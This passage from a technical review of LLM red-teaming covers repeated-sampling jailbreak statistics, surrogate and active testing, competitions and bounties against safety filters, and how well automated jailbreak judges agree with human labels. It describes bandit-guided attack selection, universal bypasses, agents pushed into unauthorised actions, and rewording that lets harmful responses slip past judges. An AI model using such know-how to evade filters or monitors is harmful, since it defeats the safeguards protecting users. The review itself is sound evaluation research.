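| Failure rate per response, 150 tries | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts seen to fail, 5 tries | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts seen to fail, 150 tries | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts with no failure in 5 tries | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Hidden failures among these | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

The failure rate per response barely changed, because both runs estimate the same average of p and five tries on each of 5,694 prompts already provide 28,470 responses. But the number of prompts seen to fail doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. Five tries are therefore enough to estimate the overall rate, but they miss about half of the weak prompts found for Qwen.

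These figures also provide a rough outside test of the Beta method. A Beta distribution that matches Qwen's failure rate and share of failing prompts in the five-try run predicts that about 26% of prompts will fail at least once in 150 tries. The measured share was 27.3%. For Gemma, the predicted share is about 3.7%, and the measured share was 5.1%. The method again predicts too few failing prompts, and the error is proportionally larger where failures are rare and the short run contains fewer of them to fit.

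#### Ranking the prompts that looked safe

Broadwater and Broadwater then asked whether a surrogate could predict which of the apparently safe prompts would fail later. Their surrogate is a classifier built from many small decision trees. Its inputs are 1,024 numbers that represent the prompt's meaning and 35 simple features of its wording, such as its length. They trained it only on results from the five-try run, leaving out prompts from the same narrow category as those it ranked.

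For Qwen, 201 of the 493 prompts in the top 10% (40.8%) were hidden failures, compared with 16.0% of all the prompts that had looked safe, a lift of 2.54 (95% confidence interval 2.30 to 2.81). These 201 made up 25.4% of all hidden failures. For Gemma, 40 of the 561 prompts in the top 10% were hidden failures, a lift of 1.87 (1.34 to 2.36). These 40 made up 18.7% of all hidden failures.

A perfect ranking would have reached a lift of 10 for Gemma but only 6.2 for Qwen, which had more hidden failures than could fit in the top 10%. Both surrogates did much better than chance but fell well short of a perfect ranking.

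| Ranking | Lift, Qwen | Lift, Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, meaning and wording | 2.54 | 1.87 |
| Surrogate, all available features | 2.50 | 2.06 |
| Surrogate, wording only | 2.48 | 1.12 |
| Similarity to the five nearest known failures | 2.40 | 1.68 |
| Share of failures among the 20 nearest prompts | 2.31 | 1.82 |
| Logistic regression, meaning and wording | 1.63 | 1.54 |
| Longest prompts first | 0.82 | 1.64 |

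Choosing prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed worked nearly as well as using the surrogate. On Qwen it found 190 hidden failures, 11 fewer than the surrogate did. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the tendency of similar prompts to fail together, which a team could exploit without training anything. The differences between the better methods are too small to settle which is best, and Broadwater and Broadwater don't claim that any of them is.

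Logistic regression did clearly worse on Qwen. This fits the earlier evidence that effects don't simply add, though a linear model with over a thousand inputs may also have overfitted the data.

The team repeated the test on 313 prompts from another benchmark, StrongREJECT, with 25 tries each. When Qwen had a safety instruction, the top 10% had a lift of 4.98, the highest in the paper, but there were only two hidden failures and the surrogate found one. Without the instruction, the surrogate found three of 21 hidden failures, when chance would have found about two.

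#### A better use of the same calls

The lift compares the surrogate's top 10% of prompts with a random 10%, and each selected prompt gets 150 tries. For Qwen, testing the top 10% takes about 74,000 calls. The same number of calls would allow 15 more tries on each of the 4,923 prompts that had looked safe.

Spreading the calls this way can't do worse on average than a random 10%, because a prompt's chance of failing within 15 tries is always at least a tenth of its chance within 150. It would probably do much better. According to the Beta distribution fitted above, it would find about 290 of Qwen's hidden failures, compared with 201 for the surrogate and about 79 for the random 10%. It would find about 50 of Gemma's, compared with 40 for the surrogate.

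These are predictions from a fitted curve, but the stored responses would allow an exact check. The predictions show that a random 10% is a weak baseline, and that a lift of 2.54 doesn't necessarily mean the surrogate saved any calls. Ranking could still be useful, since a team could give higher-ranked prompts more tries without giving every try to the top tenth.

### Could the judge have produced the hidden failures?

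If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses, independently each time, then over 150 tries it will flag at least one response for 14% of prompts that never fail. The measured share of hidden failures for Qwen was 16.0%, so an error rate too low for most checks to detect could account for nearly all of them.

The study's check can't rule this out. One author labelled 200 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the two sets of labels agreed on 80.0%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.598. The reported precision and recall imply that the judge flagged 17 of the 104 responses the author considered safe and missed 23 of the 96 the author considered failures.

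The judge flagged only 0.63% of all Gemma's responses, so it can't be flagging safe ones at a rate of 17 in 104 across the whole experiment. The 200 responses must contain far more flagged or doubtful cases than usual, and the paper doesn't state how the team chose them. Even a random sample of 200 would be too small to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 0.1% from zero.

Broadwater and Broadwater's results for Gemma give a better limit on the false-alarm rate. Only 3.8% of its apparently safe prompts had any flagged response in 150 tries. If false alarms were spread evenly over all responses, their rate could be at most about 0.026%, even if all of Gemma's hidden failures were false. The same rate on Qwen would produce false hidden failures for at most 3.8% of prompts, about a quarter of the 16.0%, so most of Qwen's hidden failures would be real.

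But false alarms probably aren't spread evenly. All 17 in the human check were responses the judge had labeled as engaging too much with a harmful task. Qwen may write more such borderline responses than Gemma, in which case Gemma's results don't put an upper limit on Qwen's false-alarm rate.

The effect on the lift also depends on where the errors fall. Evenly spread false alarms are unpredictable, so they lower the measured lift. If they made up 3.8 points of Qwen's 16.0%, the lift for real failures would be about 3.0 rather than 2.54. If the false alarms cluster on certain subjects, part of the 2.54 would come from predicting the judge's mistakes.

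Human raters could settle much of this by reading the flagged responses for a random sample of hidden failures. An easier step would be to count only prompts with at least two flagged responses out of 150. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1% on every prompt, this would cut the share of prompts falsely flagged from 14% to about 1%. It would also remove some real but very rare failures, and it would do little about errors that recur on the same prompt.

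### Estimating a failure rate from chosen tests

Active testing uses a surrogate to choose which prompts to test and still estimates the failure rate of the whole list. It draws prompts at random, giving a higher probability to those that seem likely to fail, and corrects for this with importance weights, as Li and colleagues do in their bound on unknown failures.

Suppose a list has 1,000 prompts and a surrogate marks 100 of them as risky. Thirty of those 100 fail, as do nine of the other 900, so the true failure rate is 3.9%. A team that can test 100 prompts draws 50 at random from each group.

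- Each risky prompt is five times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling, so it has a weight of 0.2. The team expects 15 failures in this group.
- Each other prompt is only 0.56 times as likely to be drawn, so it has a weight of 1.8. The team expects half a failure in this group.

The raw failure rate is 15.5%, but the correct rate, after weighting, is (15 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.8)/100 = 3.9%. Its standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for 100 prompts drawn uniformly.

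The weighted estimate is right on average even if the surrogate is bad, provided that every prompt has some chance of selection. A bad surrogate makes the estimate less precise, possibly less precise than uniform sampling. If the surrogate gives a prompt almost no chance of selection and that prompt is drawn and fails, its huge weight can distort the estimate.

#### Active testing on language models

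Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, made the method cheap enough for large models. Earlier versions retrained the surrogate after each new label. Berrada and colleagues instead give a language model a few labelled examples in its prompt and never update it. They draw each item with a probability proportional to the loss (a graded measure of error) that the surrogate predicts for the target. If N is the size of the list, M the number of tests and q the probability of drawing the chosen item at step m, the item's weight is

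v = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1].

At step m there are N − m + 1 items left, so under uniform sampling q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. The first fraction adjusts for the team never drawing the same item twice.

Active testing typically reduced the squared estimation error by 25% to 50% compared with random sampling, with a median reduction of 32% across the main experiments. Random sampling would need about 50% more samples to achieve the same 32% reduction. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for testing a model ten times its size.

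These experiments used text classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, rather than safety failures. The savings might be larger for rare failures, which most random tests miss, but only if the surrogate can predict those failures.

A result particularly relevant to safety testing came from one of the film-review experiments, where active testing with the larger surrogate did badly. The team found that 75% of the labels were wrong among the 45 items on which the target's answer disagreed most strongly with the label. A good surrogate predicts that the target will get such items right, so active testing rarely selects them. When it does select one, the wrong label gets a large weight in the estimate. Removing the items with the largest disagreements solved the problem.

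A judge's false alarm can do the same. In the example with 1,000 prompts, a false alarm on a risky prompt raises the estimated failure rate by 0.2 percentage points, while one on any other prompt raises it by 1.8. A team that uses active testing should therefore have people check the flagged responses with the largest weights first.

Berrada and colleagues also provide a method for estimating the error from a single run by resampling its weighted results. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time. The method can't detect a group of failures that the run never sampled, because the results contain no information about them.

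### One surrogate with two selection rules

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a single Gaussian process for both estimation and discovery. The surrogate starts with results from other models, so even before the first test it reflects which questions tend to be hard and which ones models tend to fail together. The Google DeepMind team gives it a separate selection rule for each task.

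To estimate the average failure rate, surrogate-guided search selects the test that would most reduce uncertainty about that average. A test is valuable if its result would change the predictions for many other inputs. The choice doesn't depend on the scores seen so far, so a team can choose a whole batch in advance.

To find failures, the search first keeps only the inputs that might plausibly fail, those whose predicted score plus a multiple of its standard deviation reaches a threshold. It then selects the most uncertain of these, to avoid returning to near-copies of failures it has already found.

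#### Where the savings come from

Huang and colleagues report that the estimation method needed 8 to 65 times fewer samples than its competitors to get within one percentage point of the true rate. This reduction is much larger than the one active testing achieved, and it depends heavily on the starting information.

They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on nine benchmarks, using at most 1% of the questions. When the method had other models' scores on the same questions, its error was smaller than that of random sampling on all nine benchmarks. This was true even when it selected its questions at random, so much of the benefit came from the other models' scores. A version that had only a general-purpose representation of each question's text did worse than random sampling on seven of the nine benchmarks, and a version with a tuned representation did worse on five.

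Old scores can also mislead, and using scores from models that behave differently from the target raised the error by up to 100 times. The method therefore looks for models with similar results and gives no estimate if it finds fewer than three. A red team testing a new filter with new templates would have no earlier scores for its prompts, so its situation would be close to that of the versions that did badly.

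Huang and colleagues prove that ProEval's estimate is unbiased if the new model's scores come from the same distribution as the old models' scores. Active testing's importance-weighted estimate is unbiased without that assumption. Berrada and colleagues found weighting more reliable than an estimate computed directly from the predictions of a surrogate that takes little compute. When deciding whether to release a system that may fail in new ways, it seems worth running some extra tests to avoid ProEval's stronger assumption.

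#### Why one design can't do both jobs best

In the example with 1,000 prompts, a team that only wants to find failures should test all 100 risky prompts. It would find 30 failures, compared with about 16 from the weighted design and about four from uniform sampling. But it would learn nothing about the other 900 prompts, so a team that wants to estimate the overall failure rate has to use some of its tests on prompts that are probably safe.

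The two jobs also differ in how often the team should repeat a prompt. In the Beta distribution fitted to Qwen's results, tries on the same prompt have a correlation of about 0.63. By the correction for grouped tests that Kaur uses, this makes five tries on one prompt only as informative as about 1.4 tries on different prompts for estimating the failure rate of a larger population of prompts. A team estimating this rate should test as many different prompts as it can. Repeated tries are useful when the team wants to know whether a particular prompt fails one time in a hundred or never, because tests on other prompts cannot establish that.

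## Evidence from competitions, human testers and developers' own tests

In the studies so far, researchers decided which prompts to test, against which target and how many times. They have much less control in competitions, bug bounties and government tests, where real defences face people who can invent prompts that no template contains, sometimes while the defenders are still making changes. But testers put in unequal effort, and nobody has a full list of the bypasses they missed.

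### People against an automated search

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. When they adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. They also ran an online competition with prize money and over 500 participants, and 29 of its scenarios were also used to test an automated search.

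In each scenario, an AI agent works on a task for a user while the attacker tries to make it carry out a different, unauthorised action. This is not the same failure as answering a harmful request, although several of the defences were filters. It is easier to verify, because a program can usually check what the agent did. (Human judges settled appeals when the program got it wrong.)

The search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, using up to 800 queries on each. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario, and the best participant needed as few as 50 queries.

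Nasr and colleagues point out that the 100% figure treats all participants as a single attacker. Hundreds of people could try a scenario, while the search ran on it only once. The search's results varied a lot between runs, so several runs would probably have broken more scenarios. The search also tended to stop improving after 100 to 200 queries, so four runs of 200 queries might have been a better use of the same budget.

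Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them (about 22), compared with 69% (20) for the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The best person's lead was only two scenarios, and participants didn't put equal effort into each one. A large crowd clearly beat one automated run here, but the evidence that a skilled individual would is weak.

The search also did far better than a fixed attack taken from a benchmark. With one of the stronger models as the agent, the search got past four filters in 71% to 94% of cases, compared with 0% to 28% for the fixed attack. The filter that blocked the most attacks also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

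Some of the competition's other figures are hard to interpret without controls. On five of six models, a larger share of submissions succeeded with one of the filters on than without it (23.8% against 9.3% on one of them). More likely, this happened because the two challenges attracted different people or because participants reused what they had learned in one of them, as the filter is very unlikely to have helped the attackers. The competition also rewarded the shortest successful prompt, so anyone with a working prompt had a reason to submit many variants of it.

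### Dividing a limited number of attempts

Two university teams faced a version of the choice between random and guided search in a competition where they attacked coding assistants built by other teams. In *RedTWIZ*, Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025) had seven kinds of attack and a limited number of conversations with each defender. They could rotate through the seven (round robin) or use a bandit, which shifts attempts toward the attacks that have worked.

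Before choosing, they simulated the competition on three general-purpose models. Each simulation consisted of 200 round-robin attempts to gather information, then 200 attempts under the rule being tested. The table gives the success rates for the second 200.

| Rule | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Amazon Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | 78% | 29% | 80% |
| Best so far, with some random picks | 85% | 57% | 85% |
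| Highest optimistic estimate | 84% | 65.5% | 87.5% |
| Thompson sampling | 84% | 70.5% | 87% |

Horal and colleagues conclude that every bandit significantly outperformed round robin. But with 200 attempts per rule, chance can produce a gap of seven or eight percentage points, so only the gains on Claude are clear. On the other two models, most attacks worked most of the time, so there was little room to improve on round robin by choosing among them.

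The figures also leave out the first 200 attempts, which didn't count toward a team's score. A red team that pays for every query should count them. If those attempts succeed at the round-robin rate, the best result on Claude falls from 70.5% to about 50%, which is still well above 29%.

The team chose the rule that used optimistic estimates because it spread attempts more evenly across the seven attacks. In the second tournament, the team made 200 attempts against each of five defenders, with success rates ranging from 15.5% to 66%. The rule never selected one kind of attack against two of the defenders, although that attack succeeded two thirds of the time against another. The team therefore couldn't learn from the tournament whether the attack's early failures against those two defenders were bad luck.

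Over three tournaments, the team's official success rate rose from 27.83% without a bandit to 34.93% with one, then fell to 12.29% when a second bandit also chose the type of malicious request. These figures are very weak evidence of the bandits' effect, because the number of attacks grew from four to seven between the first two tournaments and the defenders changed too. Horal and colleagues attribute the final drop to tougher defenders.

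*ASTRA* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used a bandit algorithm to choose among hand-made prompt categories in the second tournament and switched to structured exploration in the third. This method describes each prompt by several attributes and groups the values of each attribute into broader and narrower classes. A success raises the priority of other prompts in the same classes, much as a surrogate fitted to slot values would.

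Against one defender, the team's success rate on questions about software security rose from 22% to over 90%. On coding tasks, its success rate against the same defender fell by about 20%, mainly because of errors by the team's own judge, according to a manual inspection. The organisers hid the defenders' names, so the team inferred which defender was which across rounds from the wording of their refusals.

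In a simulation that gives a cleaner comparison, Xu and colleagues ran both methods 1,000 times on 30 types of prompt. Structured exploration found weaknesses faster in the first 100 to 300 conversations, after which both methods settled on the same vulnerable types and had similar success rates. This makes sense because a plain bandit can learn about 30 types one by one given enough tries, but couldn't do that with 100,000 prompts.

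However, the team set the simulated success rates from averages for each attribute in the tournament data. This guaranteed that prompts with similar attributes had similar success rates, a condition that structured exploration depends on.

### How instructions shape the results

Human testers and automated attackers both start from written instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from a single line to several hundred words. Some covered any bad behaviour, while others were limited to one risk, defined in detail.

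To measure the effect, the team rewrote the instructions from five real exercises for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. A language model wrote 100 attacks from each version, and the team ran each attack against five models, for 22,500 attempts in total.

Instructions that included examples had a success rate of 21.7%, compared with 14.4% for those without. Instructions that defined the harm had a lower success rate than those that didn't (15.1% against 18.7%). Short and long instructions both had higher success rates than medium-length ones. But each of the five original documents either had examples or didn't, and the same was true of definitions, so other differences between these few documents could explain both gaps.

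The evidence about the kind of harm is better because the team varied the harm deliberately. Naming a different kind of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, not much less than the factor of 1.31 for switching to a different target model. Testers could also miss a model's failures by describing the harm in more detail. On one well-guarded model, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named physical harm in general and about 5% when they were more specific.

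When a red team finds few failures, the result may therefore reflect its instructions as much as the system. Feffer and colleagues argue that an exercise can't certify that a system is free of harms its instructions left out. Their experiment had no human participants and relied on one judge, so the size of the effect on people is unknown.

### Developers' and governments' tests of filters

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on filters built for deployment. It pays outsiders to look for a universal bypass, a single method that works across a fixed list of questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models grade the answers against a checklist, so human experts have not confirmed the counts below.

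*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the first of these programmes, estimates from usage logs that testers spent 4,720 hours testing, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports further human testing of that filter design and of two replacements. It counts a method as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of eight questions, the method gets an answer detailed enough to earn at least half of an unprotected model's checklist score.

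| Filter system | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal bypasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter that reads prompt and response together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage version of the combined filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |

Testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four universal bypasses of the older design. The only universal bypass of the combined filter took 100 hours.

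*Constitutional Classifiers++* presents the combined filter as substantially more robust, with about half as many vulnerabilities per query, but the counts are too small to establish this. If both systems were equally vulnerable and each query had the same chance of success, the combined filter would have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. The two filters also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments before testing the two-stage version. The difference in discovery times also suggests that the combined filter is more robust, but it is based on four bypasses of one filter and one of the other.

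The UK AI Security Institute tests systems from several developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that its testers have found vulnerabilities in every system they tested, but that experts needed 40 times as much effort for one model as for another released six months earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that, between these two models, the time needed to find a universal bypass rose from minutes to several hours.

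These times apply only to the requests that the team tried. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the institute's red team said that getting past one model's safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The developer had concentrated its defences on biological misuse. Reporting only the five hours would make the model look about 30 times harder to break than it was for the other requests.

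The UK AI Security Institute combines expert testers with automation. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes an algorithm that sent thousands of prompts to one system after the system had refused. It also reports that the team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal bypasses of the best-defended systems. Times measured with older tools may therefore overstate how much protection a filter now gives.

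Large totals are no easier to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute says a joint exercise with the company Gray Swan identified 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. Calculating a failure rate from that total requires the number of attempts. To list the repairs needed, developers would need a rule for when two successful attacks count as the same vulnerability.

### When testers find no bypass

The two-stage filter shows that a clean test result can be misleading. Testers in Anthropic's bounty programme sent it 569,000 queries without finding a universal bypass, but experts outside the programme found several using substantial effort and automated tools. The zero-failure bound, which would put the failure rate below about one in 190,000, does not apply here because it assumes that queries are drawn at random. The testers chose their queries, and the outside experts, who had better tools,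 chose different ones.

Testers spent over 1,700 hours on Anthropic's final system without finding a universal bypass. If their chance of success per hour was constant, the discovery rate is below about one per 570 hours, with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to testers with similar skills and tools who are after the same eight answers, and it doesn't rule out a method that gets five of the eight.

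Some reports give the number of testers and prompts. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), for example, says that an outside company with over 150 experts wrote more than 9,700 adversarial prompts in 20 categories, an average of about 485 per category. Even if none of the prompts in a category had succeeded and they had been a random sample, the upper bound on the success rate in that category would be about 0.6%. Experts don't write prompts at random, however, so the bound doesn't strictly apply.

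If a report omits the budget, readers can hardly tell how much evidence "no bypass found" provides that a filter is strong. Suppose a certain team takes 30 hours on average to break a weak filter and 3,000 to break a strong one, again with a constant chance of success per hour. The team would report "no bypass found" after either 10 or 100 hours without success, but the 10 hours would raise the odds that the filter is strong by a factor of only 1.4, and the 100 hours would raise them by a factor of 27.

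Failing to describe the searched space is a worse omission, because more hours of testing can't make up for it. The model that took five hours to break on biology would have passed a four-hour test limited to biology, even though its other safeguards failed in ten minutes. Nasr and colleagues argue that a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". How strongly that failure supports the filter depends on how hard the testers tried and where they looked, so a reader who knows neither has little reason to think the filter is strong.

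## Studies that check automated judges against human labels

Most success rates in these studies come from an automated judge, and a test that finds no bypass also depends on a judge's ability to detect one. Researchers check a judge by comparing its labels with human labels on a sample of responses. In published checks, agreement ranges from almost perfect to close to chance.

### Measuring agreement

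Suppose people label 1,000 responses and call 200 of them harmful. Two judges classify the same responses, and each makes 100 mistakes.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses flagged (of 200) | 180 | 110 |
| Harmless responses flagged (of 800) | 80 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 69% | 92% |
| Recall | 90% | 55% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 1.25% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.72 | 0.63 |
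| Attack success rate it would report | 26% | 12% |

Precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful, recall is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless responses that it flags. If the true success rate is 20%, a judge whose mistakes are mostly false alarms might report 26%, while one whose mistakes are mostly misses might report 12%. When a paper gives only its judge's accuracy, readers can't tell whether its success rate is too high or too low.

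Cohen's kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Judge A flags 26% of responses and people flag 20%, so the two would agree by chance on 0.26 × 0.20 + 0.74 × 0.80 = 64.4% of them. That gives a kappa of (0.90 − 0.644)/(1 − 0.644) = 0.72. A judge that never flagged anything would be 80% accurate here but have a kappa of 0.

Precision also depends on how common harmful responses are. If only 10 of 1,000 responses were harmful, judge A, with the same error rates, would flag nine of them along with 99 harmless ones. Its precision would fall to 8%, and its reported success rate would be 10.8% when the true rate was 1%.

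A team that knows a judge's recall and false-alarm rate can correct the reported rate. The true rate is (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate), which gives 20% for both judges in the table. In the second example it gives the correct 1%, but with 1,000 responses the standard error is about 1.2 percentage points, so the estimate is nearly useless. For a filter that stops almost everything, a team needs a judge with very few false alarms.

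### How judges reach a verdict

Besides matching refusal phrases, researchers have used general moderation classifiers, which detect harmful language whether or not the response answers the request. These classifiers can flag insults and may miss dangerous instructions written in neutral language.

A classifier fine-tuned to judge responses takes both the request and the response as input. The HarmBench classifier, based on Meta's Llama 2, judges whether the response is an instance of the requested behaviour by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

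Other judges are general-purpose language models with written instructions. Some give a single verdict, which can depend on the wording of the question. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) tested seven vision-language models on 15 equivalent wordings of the same safety question. For the same input, the probability that a model assigned to "unsafe" had an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30 across wordings. With a threshold of 0.5, that is often enough to reverse the verdict.

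StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, introduced, uses a rubric. A language model decides whether the response is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2.

A refusal scores 0, and so does a vague response that convinces nobody.

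JADES divides the request into weighted sub-questions, finds the sentences in the response that are relevant to each, and scores each answer on five levels. The total is the weighted sum of these scores. For example, if the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the answers score 1, 0.5 and 0, the total is 0.65. Another judge, JailMeter, extracts the parts of the response relevant to the request and judges only those.

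### Successes with little in them

Souly and colleagues developed StrongREJECT because published success rates didn't match the responses they saw. When they tried to reproduce one attack with a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4, most of the outputs were vacuous or incoherent.

To test how common this was, they collected responses to 60 harmful requests under 17 attacks. Five hired labellers rated 1,361 of these responses, and they used the median rating as the standard. The table compares several judges with these ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives the correlation between each judge's ranking of the attacks and the human ranking for one target model.

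| Judge | Average error (judge minus human) | Average size of error | Correlation of attack rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal matching | +0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | +0.21 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | −0.16 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |

Refusal matching overestimated harm by almost half the scale, and it tended to rank the less harmful attacks higher. The moderation classifier looked fairly accurate over all responses, with an average error of 0.20, because it rarely flagged anything. Its average error was 0.76 over the responses that people had rated as at least partly harmful.

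These averages depend on the mix of responses. Few attacks worked on the three ordinary models, so the team added a fourth whose developers had removed its safety training. StrongREJECT's designers also first tested it on requests they had chosen to be easy to grade. The HarmBench classifier, which another team made, did nearly as well, so the gap between it and StrongREJECT matters less than the gap between these two and the older methods.

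Souly and colleagues suspected that attacks which prevent refusals also make answers worse. They tested 37 attacks on the model without safety training, which would answer anyway, and on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions. In both experiments, the attacks that most reduced refusals in safety-trained models tended to produce worse answers. However, the researchers counted refusals by string matching, so an attack that only garbled the response would lower both the refusal count and the quality of the answers. This could explain some of the pattern.

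### Six evaluators on the same responses

By 2026 several newer judges had appeared, each validated on its own data. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Yujie Mu, September 2026) compares six of them. Five need a general-purpose language model, and Mu ran all five with Qwen3.8-27B, with its refusal behaviour removed. The sixth is the HarmBench classifier.

The first dataset, JailbreakQR, has 400 responses, including refusals, from four older models to five families of attack. Three people labelled each response as a failure, a partial success or a success, and Mu counted partial successes as successes. The second dataset, JailMeter-Eva, excludes refusals and has 330 responses from GPT-4o mini to eight families of attack. Humans labelled 73 of these responses as successes.

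JADES matched human labels most often on both datasets, followed by StrongREJECT and then the HarmBench classifier. On JailbreakQR their accuracies were 92.3%, 89.5% and 88.3%. JailbreakBench and JailbreakRadar, two judges that rely on one prompted verdict, did noticeably worse. JailbreakRadar's criteria count a response as a success if it merely expresses willingness to help, so some of the mismatch with human labels probably comes from that definition.

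On JailMeter-Eva, a judge that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 78%, so the kinds of error are more informative than the accuracy. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Evaluator | Successes flagged (of 73) | False alarms (of 257) | Accuracy | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 67 | 10 | 95.2% | 23.3% |
| StrongREJECT | 65 | 15 | 93.0% | 24.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 55 | 30 | 85.5% | 25.8% |

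The human labels give a success rate of 22.1%. Even JailbreakBench's estimate is within four points of that, because its misses and false alarms largely cancel. On this dataset, JailbreakBench could be adequate for a team that wants only an overall rate, but not for one looking for working bypasses to fix, since more than a third of the responses it flagged as successful attacks were failures.

#### How firm is the ranking?

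Over both datasets, JADES made 47 mistakes and StrongREJECT made 65. If they never made a mistake on the same response, that gap would be 1.7 standard errors, which chance could produce. The gap would be stronger evidence of a real difference if the two judges shared many mistakes, but Mu doesn't report how many they shared. The model both judges use also ran at temperature 1.0, so its verdicts can change between runs.

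JADES and JailbreakQR come from the same team, as do JailMeter and JailMeter-Eva. Mu acknowledges that a judge and its dataset may share assumptions about what counts as success. The results are somewhat reassuring, because JADES also came first on JailMeter-Eva, where JailMeter did not reach the top three.

Mu also aimed to test consistency across attack families, but the results are totals for each dataset. The top three judges rank in the same order on two different mixtures of attacks. This is weaker evidence of consistency than separate results for all thirteen sets of responses would be, because a judge could fail badly on one family and still keep its rank.

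The ranking changes when the judges run on a different model. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, ran the same two leading judges with Gemini 3 Flash on the 262 responses in JailbreakQR that people had labelled as clear successes or clear failures. StrongREJECT was 92.0% accurate and JADES 81.3%. StrongREJECT flagged every success, with a precision of 84.7%. JADES was more precise, at 90.5%, but missed 35% of the successes.

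These figures imply a success rate of about 52% under StrongREJECT and about 32% under JADES, compared with roughly 45% under the human labels. Leaving out partial successes may explain some of the reversal. But a team that chooses JADES because of Mu's ranking can't assume that it will still rank first on a different model.

Neither dataset can establish the very low false-alarm rates that repeated sampling requires. Even a judge with no false alarms on the 257 failures in JailMeter-Eva could have a true false-alarm rate as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. In the comparison of five tries with 150, a rate of 0.1% was enough to cast doubt on most of the hidden failures.

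### Four judges and four success rates

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared the HarmBench classifier with three small language models that answered a single yes/no question. Three people labeled each of the 596 responses to HarmBench requests used in the test, and the majority judged about 45% of the responses harmful. The last column of the table was calculated from the published precision and recall.

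| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

A developer could thus report a success rate of 53% or 3% for the same responses. Gao recommends that papers publish precision and recall for a labelled sample of their own data and multiply the reported success rate by the precision. This works for the classifier, whose corrected rate is 44%. But it doesn't account for harmful responses that a judge misses, so the corrected rate for Qwen2.5-7B is only 8%. Dividing by recall as well would correct the total, but with a recall of 17%, the estimate would rest on very few real successes.

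Gao also advises researchers to prefer a dedicated classifier to a prompted language model. The evidence is limited because the prompted models had at most about 7 billion parameters and Gao didn't tune their instructions. HarmBench's developers had also built this dataset to validate their own classifier. In Mu's comparison, two judges that prompt a larger model did better than that classifier.

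#### Can a harmful response escape the judge?

Gao then altered responses that the judges had correctly flagged, leaving the harmful text intact. Superficial changes reversed more than half of each prompted judge's verdicts. Nearly all of these changes failed to reverse the classifier's verdicts, but an attack that used the classifier's internal weights reversed most of the verdicts it was tried on. Two people checked a sample of 80 reversed verdicts and, after settling five disagreements, found that all 80 responses still contained the harmful content.

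A judge's recall can therefore depend on style. If a new defence makes a model write more cautiously around the same harmful content, the measured attack success rate may fall without any gain in safety. Comparing two defences requires human labels on responses from both, because the judge may miss a larger share of the harmful responses under one.

### Almost perfect, or close to guessing?

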